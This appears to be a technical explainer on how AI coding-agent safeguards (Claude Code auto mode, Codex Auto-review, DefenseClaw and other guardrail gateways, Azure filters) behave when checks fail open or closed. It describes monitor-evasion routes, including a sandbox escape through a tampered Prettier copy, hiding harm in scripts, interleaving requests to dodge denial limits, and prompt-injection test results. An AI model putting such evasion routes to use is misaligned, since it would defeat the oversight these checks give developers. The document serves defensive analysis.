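The error rates apply to checks that return an answer. When a check fails, the outcome depends partly on where it runs. Claude Code can send a separate request to the classifier, and since September 2026 it can also have Anthropic's server review actions as part of the request that produces the agent's next step. The table combines the cases Anthropic documents for both arrangements. The last row refers to a hook, which is a script that a user or company installs to run at set points in the agent's work and that may rewrite a tool call.

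| What went wrong | What happens to the action | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier model is unavailable or times out | It doesn't run | The agent usually tries again after a few seconds |
| The classifier's answer is unreadable | It doesn't run | A retry usually succeeds |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier request | It doesn't run | The agent goes on to other tasks |
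| The conversation is too long for the classifier request | In an interactive session, it runs only if the user approves | Claude Code prompts the user if it can't shorten the conversation |
| The server gives no verdict | It doesn't run | The agent learns whether one retry may help; ten responses in a row without a verdict stop the turn |
| A hook changes the input after the server's review | Claude Code can deny it | The agent issues the call again for a new review |

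Auto mode fails closed in all six cases, since no action runs unless the classifier or a person has approved it. The cases differ in how Claude Code recovers. A retry may fix a timeout, but it won't help when the conversation is too long, because the next request will be at least as long. In that case, Claude Code tries to shorten the conversation or asks the user.

A different failure occurs when the input changes after review, because a verdict exists but applies to another action. For example, the server might approve a call that archives orders older than a year, and a hook might then change the cutoff to a month. If Claude Code accepted the old verdict, it would run an unreviewed call.

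After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code ends the turn and shows the user a warning. This limit is for faults that retries don't fix, such as a company gateway that cuts responses short so that no verdict ever arrives. The user's next message resets the count, and denials caused by a hook's change don't count toward the ten. Claude Code also waits before some of the denials so that the agent doesn't retry immediately.

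Claude Code treats a server that fails to review one action differently from a server that doesn't review the session at all. If a response ends early or its review results are unreadable, Claude Code denies the action, since the lost verdict may have been a block. If a response is complete but has no review results, the route probably doesn't support server review, and Claude Code has normally gone back to its own classifier requests. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic removed this fallback for most sessions where the user has turned off telemetry or feature flags. In those sessions, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the call, unless the user chose the local classifier in advance.

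An outage could also leave the database migration from earlier half-finished, because archive_records and the command that switches the application back both need review. Anthropic advises continuing with read-only tasks and returning to the blocked action later. Explicit rules apply before the classifier, so a team can also write a narrow allow rule for the command that switches the application back, which lets the agent run it during an outage.

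### How the behaviour changed during 2026

Much of this behaviour is recent. Anthropic's documentation often gives version numbers without dates, but other records help date them. Version 2.1.205 was current on 17 July, and *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that 2.1.219 was the first version to recognise Claude Opus 5, which came out in late July. TechDevNotes' release log, *claude code*, dates version 2.1.263 to 8 September, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) uses 2.1.322 as its baseline for 12 November. The June entry comes from Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026).

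| Version | Date in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1.183 | 19 June | Auto mode blocks destructive git commands and commands that destroy infrastructure |
| 2.1.216 | Second half of July | Claude Code renews an expired login and retries the check once; before, every check failed until the renewal |
| 2.1.225 | Late July or August | Refusals by the separate safety filter get their own message and stop counting as blocks |
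| 2.1.280 | September to November | Claude Code stops the turn after ten responses without a server verdict; before, it denied each action and never stopped |
| 2.1.302 | September to November | On a direct connection to Anthropic, Claude Code shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the server's check |

Another change, on 3 November, concerned subagents, the additional agents that Claude Code starts to handle part of a job. Before then, when the check had no answer for a subagent's tool call, nothing appeared in the user's main view. The system failed closed, but the user might not have known why the work had stalled.

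### Refusals that aren't judgments of danger

When the classifier blocks an action as dangerous, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, usually the name of the rule that matched. It also instructs the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. This works well when the classifier has actually judged the action dangerous. For example, an agent that wanted to force-push may find that an ordinary push is enough.

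The same message would mislead the agent after a failed check. For example, a developer might ask the agent to analyse a piece of malware. The code is then part of the conversation, and when Claude Code sends the conversation to the classifier, a separate filter on Anthropic's systems may refuse the whole request, even if the agent's next action is a harmless command to run the tests. If the agent receives the same refusal as for a dangerous command, it may conclude that testing is forbidden, give up a sound plan or try something riskier. Claude Code therefore tells the agent that the refusal isn't a judgment that the action is unsafe, and that it should continue with other tasks instead of retrying.

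The user also sees the difference. A real block appears as a denial with a reason, and the user can review it in a list and permit a retry. After a failed check, the user reads in a dim line that the action didn't run because the check had no usable answer. The distinction saves the user from looking for a mistake in the classifier's rules when the problem is a network fault, which an allow exception wouldn't fix.

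The distinction also matters for the repeated-block limits. If the classifier blocks an action three times in a row or 20 times in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Users can't change either limit. When there is no user to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent keeps working, although Anthropic said around the time of launch that Claude Code ended the process.

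Three blocks in a row are strong evidence that something is wrong. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce three consecutive wrongful blocks less than once in ten million sets of three calls, but errors usually aren't independent. The agent may be trying to do something the user wouldn't want, or the classifier may lack a fact, such as that a certain server belongs to the company. A person can resolve either problem.

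A refusal by the separate filter is evidence of neither. The material that triggered it stays in the conversation, so the filter is likely to refuse every later check too. Anthropic stopped counting these refusals in version 2.1.225. Before that, three harmless commands would have paused auto mode and made the agent look as though it were resisting the rules.

The exemption has a drawback, because the limits also bring in a person when work has stalled. The count of ten now does this for missing server verdicts. Anthropic describes no such limit for cases where the filter refuses Claude Code's own classifier requests, although retries can't fix this fault. The agent could go through a long list of tasks and have each shell command refused, with only dim lines to alert the user. A separate count that ended in a plain message, such as "start a new conversation or approve actions yourself",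 would bring in the user without treating the refusals as misconduct.

### Missing facts in a working check

A check can return a verdict and still lack a fact it needs. Auto mode handles three such cases in three different ways.

The command `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes the folder whose path is stored in the variable VAR, along with everything in it, without asking for confirmation. If nothing in the conversation available to the classifier gives VAR a value, the classifier blocks the command because it can't determine what the command would delete. The block clears if the user names the path or the agent repeats the command with the actual path written out. Blocking is a reasonable default because the deletion may be permanent and could reach far beyond the project, while the agent can usually find the path in one step. Writing out the path also ensures that the classifier reviews the same path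 that the command deletes.

The classifier may also lack information about whether outsiders can read a repository. It doesn't block the agent from pushing code there for that reason alone. Anthropic's default is to treat a repository as private unless its host and name, or other evidence, indicate otherwise.

The classifier is more lenient here than with deletions, even though a leak can be harder to undo. A backup may restore a deleted folder, but nobody can reliably withdraw a document once strangers have copied it. The rules differ because the missing fact matters less often for pushes. Developers push code all day, mostly to the repository it came from, and a push that adds ordinary changes there rarely exposes anything new. Blocking every push to a repository of unknown visibility would stop a lot of harmless work. Other rules also cover the worst leaks, since the classifier is meant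 to block passwords and personal data even on their way to a private repository.

That leaves confidential material that isn't a password, personal data or obviously sensitive, such as a product plan copied from another project. If the classifier wrongly treats the repository as private, the plan could become public. The agent can look up the visibility, but Claude Code removes tool results from its own classifier requests, so the result doesn't reach the classifier. Claude Code could make the lookup itself and pass on the answer, as it already does for unsaved work. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards changes, it runs `git status` and passes on whether there is unsaved work to lose. In its August announcement, Anthropic says that auto mode now checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, so the assumption should matter less often. Where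 the answer is still unknown, blocking only confidential material from other projects would cause little disruption.

The third missing fact is the classifier's verdict on a subagent's work. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

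Withholding the report wouldn't undo anything, because the subagent has already acted. Its actions went through the same decision order as the main agent's, and the main agent's next actions will too. If the classifier is still down then, it can't approve them. The final review is an additional check, so losing it is less serious than losing the only check on a deletion.

The weak point is again the exemption for file edits. A subagent that has read a hostile web page might recommend a small code change that contains a security hole. The main agent could make the change without review by the classifier, and the note to verify the subagent's work might not prevent it. A safer default would send file edits to the classifier until the missing review has succeeded. That would slow the work only during an outage, when much of it has stopped anyway.

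Anthropic has a rule for the missing fact in all three cases. Scripts are harder to handle because the classifier may not detect that their contents are missing. The classifier reads the agent's tool calls, which include the code of any script the agent wrote during the session. But when the agent runs a script that was already in the repository, the classifier may receive only a command such as `make migrate`.

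*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval step, a difference of nine tasks that chance could explain. Auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. The classifier was an OpenAI model, so the numbers don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. But a better model wouldn't remove the underlying problem, because no classifier can tell two identical commands apart without information about what they run.

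Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox first, shows a reviewer what changed, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer objects. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%. Like any local sandbox, it wouldn't help with archive_records, which runs on someone else's server.

### Arguments that remain open

Anthropic and Wu and colleagues reach different conclusions about what a reviewer should read. Anthropic keeps tool results away from the classifier because they may contain an attacker's instructions, and it found that a fuller transcript made the verdicts worse. Wu and colleagues found that giving their reviewer the full conversation instead of the command alone reduced harm from 44.1% to 17.6% of dangerous tasks, but raised wrongful blocks of the harmless twins from 52.0% to 61.8%. Adding a report of the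 command's observed effects reduced harm to 7.8% and wrongful blocks to 1.0%. These results are compatible if the useful addition is a short list of facts collected by trusted software, as Claude Code does with `git status`. Even such a list might contain hostile text, for example in a file name, and the tests of Caper included no attacker who tried that.

People also disagree about how far to trust Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic commissioned tests of 72 attacks that planted instructions in material the agent would read. Each ran ten times against each model, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who has long written about such attacks, asked for more independent confirmation. The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Even with no permission check running,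 on average only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gives better evidence about the classifier because Apollo inserted synthetic attacks directly into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

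Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the claim that auto mode is safer, but users chose their own modes and may have given the agent different work in each. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, a mode with more false alarms would show a smaller share of harmful sessions even if it were no safer.

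Whether the user should make the final decision is also disputed. After three blocks in a row, auto mode hands the decision to the user, but Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. An agent that persists with a dangerous action could therefore reach a more lenient reviewer. But the user knows things that the classifier doesn't, such as who owns a server, and may look more carefully at a rare prompt after several refusals than at the fiftieth routine one. Anthropic's published results don't include how often users approve these particular prompts, or how often they are right to do so.

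## Codex Auto-review: a sandbox first, then a reviewer

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does much the same work as Claude Code, but it runs most commands without review. The operating system confines the commands to a sandbox, and the agent needs approval only for actions outside it. According to OpenAI, the user answers approval requests by default. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in late April 2026, sends them to a second agent instead.

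An unknown command can therefore run before anyone has worked out what it does. The design relies on the sandbox to limit any damage.

### What a command can reach

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the default limits for a project under Git version control. A command can write to files in the project folder, except in `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which holds settings for the agent itself. It can read almost any file the user can, because compilers and other tools depend on files all over the machine. It has no network access.

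Claude Code's classifier may have to judge a command like `make migrate` without seeing the script behind it. Codex can run the command in the sandbox straight away. If the script only rewrites project files, it finishes without involving a reviewer. If it tries to delete something in the user's home folder or connect to the staging database, the operating system blocks the attempt, and the agent can ask to run the command outside the sandbox.

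The reviewer must then decide whether to allow the blocked script, with more information than was available before the first attempt. It can find out why that attempt failed and can open the script, although OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer rarely makes such checks. The failed attempt may also have changed some project files before it was blocked, so a second run may start from a different state.

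Auto-review also handles file edits outside the permitted folders, blocked network requests and visits to new websites in the agent's browser. Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user.

The sandbox can't confine a remote tool such as archive_records. For MCP tools, Codex uses the tool's labels or the user's settings to decide whether a call needs approval, so a false read-only label could keep the call from reaching the reviewer.

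### Harm inside the boundary

A sandbox limits where a command can act, but the command can still do damage within those limits. For example, it can overwrite a day's uncommitted work in the project folder, or copy a password from a settings file elsewhere on the machine into a project file that the developer later publishes.

OpenAI gives a less obvious example. Many JavaScript projects keep a local copy of Prettier, a code formatter, in a folder that Git usually ignores, so a change to it may not appear when the developer reviews the agent's work. An agent could insert malicious code into this copy without leaving the sandbox. If the developer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the malicious code then runs outside the sandbox.

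No reviewer checks the agent's edit to Prettier, and the later command comes from the editor, which Codex doesn't control. OpenAI's account of the system, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), says that Auto-review shouldn't count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless. The paper recommends other monitoring as well, including of the model's written reasoning.

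### Why OpenAI stopped asking the user

Before Auto-review, Codex users mostly chose between approving each request themselves and a mode called Full Access, which has no sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the constant requests made people less safe. Some users switched to Full Access to avoid the requests, and others approved commands they didn't understand or were too tired to read.

Other users wrote rules that let whole groups of commands run outside the sandbox. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users allowed every command that starts with `python`. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex session with no sandbox and no approvals. In discussing its automatic code reviewer, OpenAI similarly argues that defences often fail because they are impractical rather than technically wrong.

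If this is right, it would be unfair to compare Auto-review with a careful engineer who reads every request, because many of the people it replaces had stopped reading the requests or had turned them off. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many users switched to Full Access, though, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

### Ten thousand actions

To show how the parts fit together, they give an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI.

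| What happened | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review, which approved them | 713 |
| Went to Auto-review, which denied them; Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Went to Auto-review, which denied them; Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests to leave the sandbox, whereas Auto-review did so for three. This 240-fold reduction is consistent with OpenAI's claim that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often. Trębacz and colleagues add that the ratios depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

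The sandbox accounts for much of the convenience. Auto-review denied about 1% of the requests it received. If it had reviewed all 10,000 actions and denied the same share, it would have denied 97 instead of seven. The real number would probably be lower, because ordinary work inside a project should look less risky than a request to leave it, but each extra review would still have taken time.

The snapshot counts interruptions but doesn't show whether the reviewer's decisions were correct. Some of the 713 approved actions may have been dangerous, and some of the seven denied ones may have been harmless. "A safer route" is OpenAI's own description of what Codex did after a denial, and an agent that gets around a refusal may look much like one that has found a better method. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for attempts to game the reviewer.

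### How OpenAI tested the reviewer

At release, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, set to reason only briefly. OpenAI measured the reviewer's convenience on real requests but tested its safety mostly on synthetic cases, because few OpenAI employees' sessions contained anything dangerous.

| What the reviewer judged | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Real requests from March 2026 to leave the sandbox, which users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
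| Synthetic overeager actions: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | Denied 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data | Denied 99.3% |
| The same test with all attack categories, including deletion and tampering | Denied 90.2% |
| Complete agent runs from MonitoringBench (Hard) | Denied at least one action in 96.1% |

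A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent will read.

The 99.1% figure doesn't measure safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. If the users were right to approve those requests, it implies a false positive rate of roughly 0.9%. At that rate, Auto-review would deny six or seven of the 720 requests in the snapshot, which is about the number it denied. So most of its denials in ordinary work may be of actions the user would have approved. Some of those users may have been wrong, though, since part of OpenAI's case for Auto-review is that people approve things carelessly.

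The drop from 99.3% to 90.2% matters for a case like archive_records, where the danger is deletion. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. That may well be correct, but if many of the test cases didn't deserve a denial, we can't tell from the test how often the reviewer allows a deletion it should block.

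MonitoringBench generously counts a run as caught if the reviewer would deny any action in it, even if the denial comes after the damage or is a false alarm about a harmless step. With a false positive rate of 0.9% and independent errors, the reviewer would deny at least one action in 36% of runs of 50 harmless actions.

OpenAI's results imply that Auto-review has a false negative rate of 9.7% on overeager actions, compared with 17% for Claude Code's classifier. This doesn't show that Auto-review is better at catching them, because Anthropic used 52 real incidents and OpenAI used synthetic ones, which may be easier to recognise. OpenAI also gives no sample sizes, so readers can't work out how much of the difference could be due to chance.

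The rates apply only to harmful actions that reach the reviewer. Suppose 40% of an agent's harmful actions stay inside the sandbox and go unreviewed. A reviewer that catches 90.3% of the rest stops 54% of the total. The sandbox limits the damage from the other 40% but doesn't prevent it.

OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own system. Its human and automated attackers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say they are fixing these weaknesses but don't expect a system of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees.

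### What the reviewer reads

Auto-review reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI keeps the agent's messages and the tool results as evidence, and it instructs the reviewer not to follow any instructions in them. The 99.3% figure suggests that this can work against the synthetic attacks, though a determined attacker could try many more variations than a fixed test contains.

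A long conversation won't fit in one review, so the software leaves some of it out. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the code change that introduced the reviewer, then called Guardian, kept about 10,000 tokens of conversation and another 10,000 of tool calls and results (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). It prioritised the user's messages because they show what the user has authorised.

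If the user's messages alone exceeded the limit, that version left out the whole transcript and told the reviewer so. The reviewer could still return a readable verdict without knowing what the user had asked for. In an interactive session, Claude Code would ask the user instead.

The first version also shortened any long piece of text in the proposed action to about 1,000 tokens and marked the cut. The reviewer received file changes in full, but an attacker could have tried to hide the harmful part of a long script in the omitted text.

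### When the reviewer doesn't answer

The first version failed closed. If the reviewer took longer than 90 seconds, the software cancelled the review and denied the request. It also denied the request if the reviewer failed to start, crashed or returned an answer the software couldn't read. If GPT-5.4 wasn't available from the user's provider, Codex used the agent's own model as the reviewer, because otherwise every request would have failed.

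The reviewer scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, and Codex approved anything below 80. When a review failed, the software filled in a score of 100. This kept the action from running, but a review that failed because of a slow connection got the same score as the most dangerous command possible. Gemini CLI's optional check also hides its errors, but it does so by returning an approval.

Vaughan (2026), in the third-party blog post *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, says the confusion also led users to look for errors in their policies when the real problem was a slow network. The original warning mentioned the timeout, but as the reason for a high-risk denial. According to Vaughan, OpenAI separated timeouts from denials in an April 2026 update.

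Codex now reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove that an action is unsafe. Vaughan says that the action still doesn't run and that a retry will probably succeed.

Codex may not treat unreadable answers the same way. Vaughan writes that when a review finishes without an assessment, Codex denies the action and rates it high-risk. He suggests that long conversations are one cause and advises users to shorten them. An agent that receives only a high-risk denial can't tell whether the conversation's length caused it.

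### After a denial

When Auto-review denies an action, Codex gives the agent the reason and forbids it to pursue the same result through a workaround or an indirect route. The agent may continue only with a substantially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask the user. For example, if the reviewer blocks it from uploading a full error log to an unfamiliar website, the agent shouldn't send the log through another site, but it could write a summary in the project folder.

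Codex also ends an agent's turn, which is its work on the user's latest message, after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The ten-denial limit catches an agent that mixes refused requests with acceptable ones. If every third request is harmless and the reviewer denies the rest, the agent never gets three denials in a row, but it reaches ten on its 14th review. An agent that has every sixth request denied can continue indefinitely.

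OpenAI describes both limits in terms of denials and says that any other result resets the count of consecutive denials. If that includes timeouts, even a long series of them would never end the turn. Claude Code has a separate limit for missing server verdicts.

Ending the turn stops an agent that is looking for a way around the rules, but it doesn't repair unfinished work. If three denials ended the turn halfway through the database migration, the application would keep searching an empty table until somebody switched it back. Codex displays a warning when it stops, so a user who is present should notice.

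A user who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve` and choose the action from a list of up to ten recent denials. The approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context. If the user approves an upload of one file to one server, the agent can't use that approval for a second file.

The retry goes back to Auto-review along with the user's approval, but Auto-review can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This protects a company from an employee who approves a forbidden transfer. It also means the user can't always correct the reviewer's mistake from inside the session, even after looking at the action carefully.

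### Changing the boundary before the reviewer

If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox before they loosen the reviewer's policy. Suppose a build program writes temporary files to a folder outside the project and triggers a review each time. The user can add that folder to the places where Codex may write, which stops those reviews and leaves every other limit in force. A looser policy might also let through requests unrelated to the build.

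Users can also write a rule that allows a specific command. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, over broad ones, such as one for `python`. But an allowed command runs outside the sandbox, and the agent can edit the project's tests without review. It could put harmful code in a test and run it with `cargo test`, with access to the network and the user's other files. Adding a writable folder doesn't create this risk, so it is the safer fix when it solves the problem.

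*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the settings OpenAI uses for its own staff. Employees must use the sandbox and can't switch to Full Access. Codex can freely reach sites on a list of expected ones, and a second list blocks others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. Codex needs approval for any domain on neither list, which is a fail-safe default with escalation.

With rules like these, the reviewer also doesn't have to decide each time whether a well-known login page is safe, and it can't be persuaded to allow Pastebin.

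### When the sandbox or the reviewer is missing

Codex can leave most commands unreviewed only because they run in a sandbox. If the sandbox fails to start and the agent continues anyway, unknown commands run with neither a sandbox nor a review. This can happen on GitLab's agent platform, where the agent runs without a sandbox if its automated job lacks the privileges to create one. The only sign is a warning in the job's log.

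GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. Administrators have to turn it on, and it can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software environment, because the check only looks for the sandbox program by name.

Developers who build their own agents with OpenAI's tools don't get Auto-review automatically. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells them to add their own check. For authorised cybersecurity work, it says the software should fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable, and should pause ambiguous or high-risk actions until a person approves them. The software should also enforce separate limits on files, networks and accounts, so that a mistaken approval doesn't give the agent access to everything.

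The same guide includes a sample check that fails open. It asks a model whether a message is a request for maths homework, and blocks the message only if the answer is exactly "true". If the model's run ends with no output, the comparison is false and the message goes through. This matters little for homework, but a developer who adapts the code to guard a tool like archive_records should reverse the test, so that the call goes ahead only if the model explicitly answers "false".

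## Guardrail gateways that allow actions when the check is unreachable

Auto mode and Auto-review each belong to a single agent. A company whose engineers use Claude Code, Codex and Cursor may want one set of rules for all three. It can install a guardrail gateway, a separate service that checks tool calls from many agents. A hook in each agent pauses every proposed call, sends the tool's name and inputs to the gateway, and waits for a response.

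This design adds a network connection and a second program to every tool call, and either can fail. If the gateway is restarting, overloaded or unreachable, the hook has to allow or block the call without the gateway's answer. The hook is usually a short script that cannot judge the call itself.

When a gateway crashes, the number of agents that lose the check depends on where the gateway runs. The DefenseClaw plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, connects by default to a gateway on the same machine, so a crash affects one person's agent. A company can instead point the plugin at a shared security server, and a crash there removes the check for every agent that uses it.

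### DefenseClaw's two settings

DefenseClaw is Cisco's open-source security layer for AI agents. Cisco's *Connectors* lists nine supported agents. Two main settings control what happens when the check breaks, and *Fail modes* explains what each one covers.

`DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY` applies when the hook can't reach the gateway or gets a server error (an HTTP status code in the 500s). Cisco includes network errors here, so timeouts presumably count too. `hook_fail_mode` applies when the gateway answers but the hook can't use the reply. The text may be malformed, the decision field may be missing, or the status code may be in the 400s, meaning the gateway rejected the hook's request. By default, DefenseClaw allows the call with a warning in all of these cases.

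Suppose an agent calls archive_records while the gateway is restarting. The hook can't connect, so it prints a warning and the call runs. On the next call, the gateway is back but returns a 500 internal error, and that call runs too. On the third call, the gateway's reply breaks off halfway. The call still runs, but this time the hook also adds an entry to a failure log. The table shows how the settings change these outcomes.

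| What the hook gets | Default settings | Only `hook_fail_mode` closed | Only strict availability on | Both changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No connection | Runs | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| A server error | Runs | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| An unreadable reply | Runs | Blocked | Runs | Blocked |
| A rejected request | Runs | Blocked | Runs | Blocked |

Setting `hook_fail_mode` to "closed" doesn't stop archive_records from running when the gateway is down, though an administrator could easily expect it to. Cisco recommends this combination of settings for what it calls strict production use by a single customer. It recommends changing both settings only for regulated systems that serve several customers and can't miss an inspection.

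The configuration file can also mislead. It may contain an older setting for each agent, such as `claude_code.fail_mode`, which defaults to "closed" but which the hooks don't read. Someone checking the file could see "closed" for an agent whose hooks fail open, and Cisco's documentation warns about this.

Even strict availability works only if the agent lets a hook block a call during an outage. Cisco's *Capability Matrix* lists Hermes and Windsurf as not allowing this. Its table lists GitHub Copilot CLI the same way, but the text below the table describes Copilot CLI as allowing it.

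For Claude Code, the command that turns on blocking also routes the agent's requests to its language model through a local DefenseClaw proxy, according to Cisco's setup guide. If the proxy and the gateway go down together, the agent probably loses access to its model. The tool call it has already proposed would run, but it couldn't propose another.

Cisco allows calls during an outage because it considers disabling a developer's tools during a gateway restart worse than a brief gap in monitoring. But it gives a reason to block calls when a reply is unusable. Such a reply probably means that something is misconfigured, and Cisco says blocking makes the problem impossible to ignore. It nevertheless recommends "open" for laptops, build machines and ordinary production.

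That default is hard to justify because a configuration error, unlike a restart, doesn't end by itself. For example, Cisco's *Gateway API* says that the gateway returns a 403 code to any request that would change the gateway's state but lacks a certain header. If a faulty hook script left out a header its requests needed, the gateway would reject them all, and every tool call would run unchecked until somebody noticed the warnings.

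### Plugins that block by default

The Prisma AIRS plugin for OpenClaw sends messages and tool calls to a scanning service from the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, the plugin fails closed by default. If the scan of a call to archive_records fails, the plugin blocks the call, with a message that the scan failed and advice to try again later.

The plugin also stores a substitute result for its other hooks to read. Its severity is "critical", but its category is "scan-failure" and every field for a detected threat is false. Software that reads the result can therefore tell a failed scan from an attack, which the first version of Codex's reviewer made difficult.

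An outage of the scanning service can stop the assistant. With all its blocking hooks on, the plugin keeps the user's message out of the conversation history and replaces the assistant's reply with an apology. One hook blocks only tools that write or edit, plus a list of sensitive tools. If the owner relied on that hook alone, archive_records would run during an outage unless the list included it.

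The plugin also rejects any configuration that combines failing closed with "probabilistic" scanning, in which the model decides whether to request a scan. If the model doesn't request one, no scan can fail, so the rule for failed scans never applies.

Inherence Labs' *OpenClaw SafeMode*, another OpenClaw plugin, distinguishes outages from configuration errors, as DefenseClaw does, but is stricter about the errors. It blocks every call when its service is unreachable, unless the user configures it otherwise, and always blocks every call when the user's access key is missing or invalid. HOL, which makes a similar guard for several agents, says that timeouts and connection failures fail closed, but its *Non-coverage contract* lists the adapter for one agent, Kimi Code, as fail-open.

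### gptme: from allowing to denying

gptme, an open-source agent, can ask a connected code editor for permission before it runs a command or writes a file. Until March 2026, it treated a failed request as permission. Bob (2026), in *Fail-Closed*, describes three places in the code that caught any error, logged a warning and returned "allowed". A timeout, a malformed reply or a dropped connection was enough. The fix changed three lines, and gptme now denies the action.

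gptme's old behaviour is harder to defend than DefenseClaw's default because gptme was asking for the client's permission, and when the request failed, the code granted that permission itself. DefenseClaw adds a check to agents that may have their own. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, Claude Code runs hooks before it applies its deny rules, ask rules and permission mode, so after a hook fails open in auto mode, archive_records should still go to the classifier.

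gptme still allows everything when nobody has set up a permission client. This is reasonable for people who never wanted approvals, but it requires the program to tell a missing check from a broken one. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* (2026) describes a guard that couldn't. Its hook got a list of dangerous patterns from a helper program. When the helper crashed, the hook received nothing, treated that as an empty list, found nothing to look for and let the action through.

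The author's machine had three versions of Python, and the helper worked with only some of them. Ordinary sessions used a working version, so the guard appeared to work, while sessions that used another version ran unprotected without warning. An example on DEV Community, a site for programmers, has a similar fault. Its hook catches its own errors and prints nothing, and Claude Code treats the lack of output as no objection.

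### What Azure does when its filter is down

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs a content filter on a model's input and output text. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The caller receives the model's text with status code 200, which normally means success.

The only sign that the reply wasn't filtered is an error in its `content_filter_results` object, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. A program that reads only the status code and the text will treat the reply as an ordinary one. In Microsoft's examples, a reply that passes the filter has no `content_filter_results` object, so a program can't treat a missing object as a sign of failure.

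The object's name has also varied. An older copy of the same Microsoft guidance calls it `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". A program that looks for the wrong name would miss the error, so a careful developer would check for both.

Unlike a gateway, Azure's filter looks for material such as hate speech and violence, with optional checks for attempts to manipulate the model. It wouldn't stop archive_records from deleting orders. But an agent's tool calls depend on the model's output, so if the check for planted instructions didn't run, those calls may follow an attacker's instructions.

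Failing open is less dangerous here than in a hook because the output hasn't done anything yet. The agent's software can check for the error before it runs a tool call, and block the call if it finds one. Developers who know about Azure's default can therefore choose whether to block such calls. But if the software streams text to a user, the user may have read it before anyone learns that the filter was down.

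### The case for failing open

tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* describes a pattern of outage in which the main model works normally all night but every user request fails for forty minutes. The safety classifier in front of the model has timed out, and the code turns each timeout into a refusal. Nobody has decided that the product should stop when the classifier does. Teams often give the classifier only a fraction of the main model's computing capacity, so it can be the first part to fail under heavy traffic.

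Most tool calls in ordinary work are harmless, so most of the calls that a broken check blocks are harmless too. Blocking them can also do damage, for example by stopping a database migration halfway through.

Unratified (2026) argues that security hooks that block during partial outages give users a reason to bypass them. A developer on a deadline who can't run any command may delete the hook and forget to restore it, so a one-minute outage could leave actions unchecked for months. This is plausible because approval prompts led some users of OpenAI's Codex to turn off the sandbox as well as the prompts, although they were reacting to frequent interruptions, not outages.

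Bob replies that if a permission system fails often enough to annoy people, its owner should make it more reliable instead of allowing everything. That is fair when the owner runs the check, but it helps less when the check is a vendor's remote service, because the customer can only wait for the vendor to fix it.

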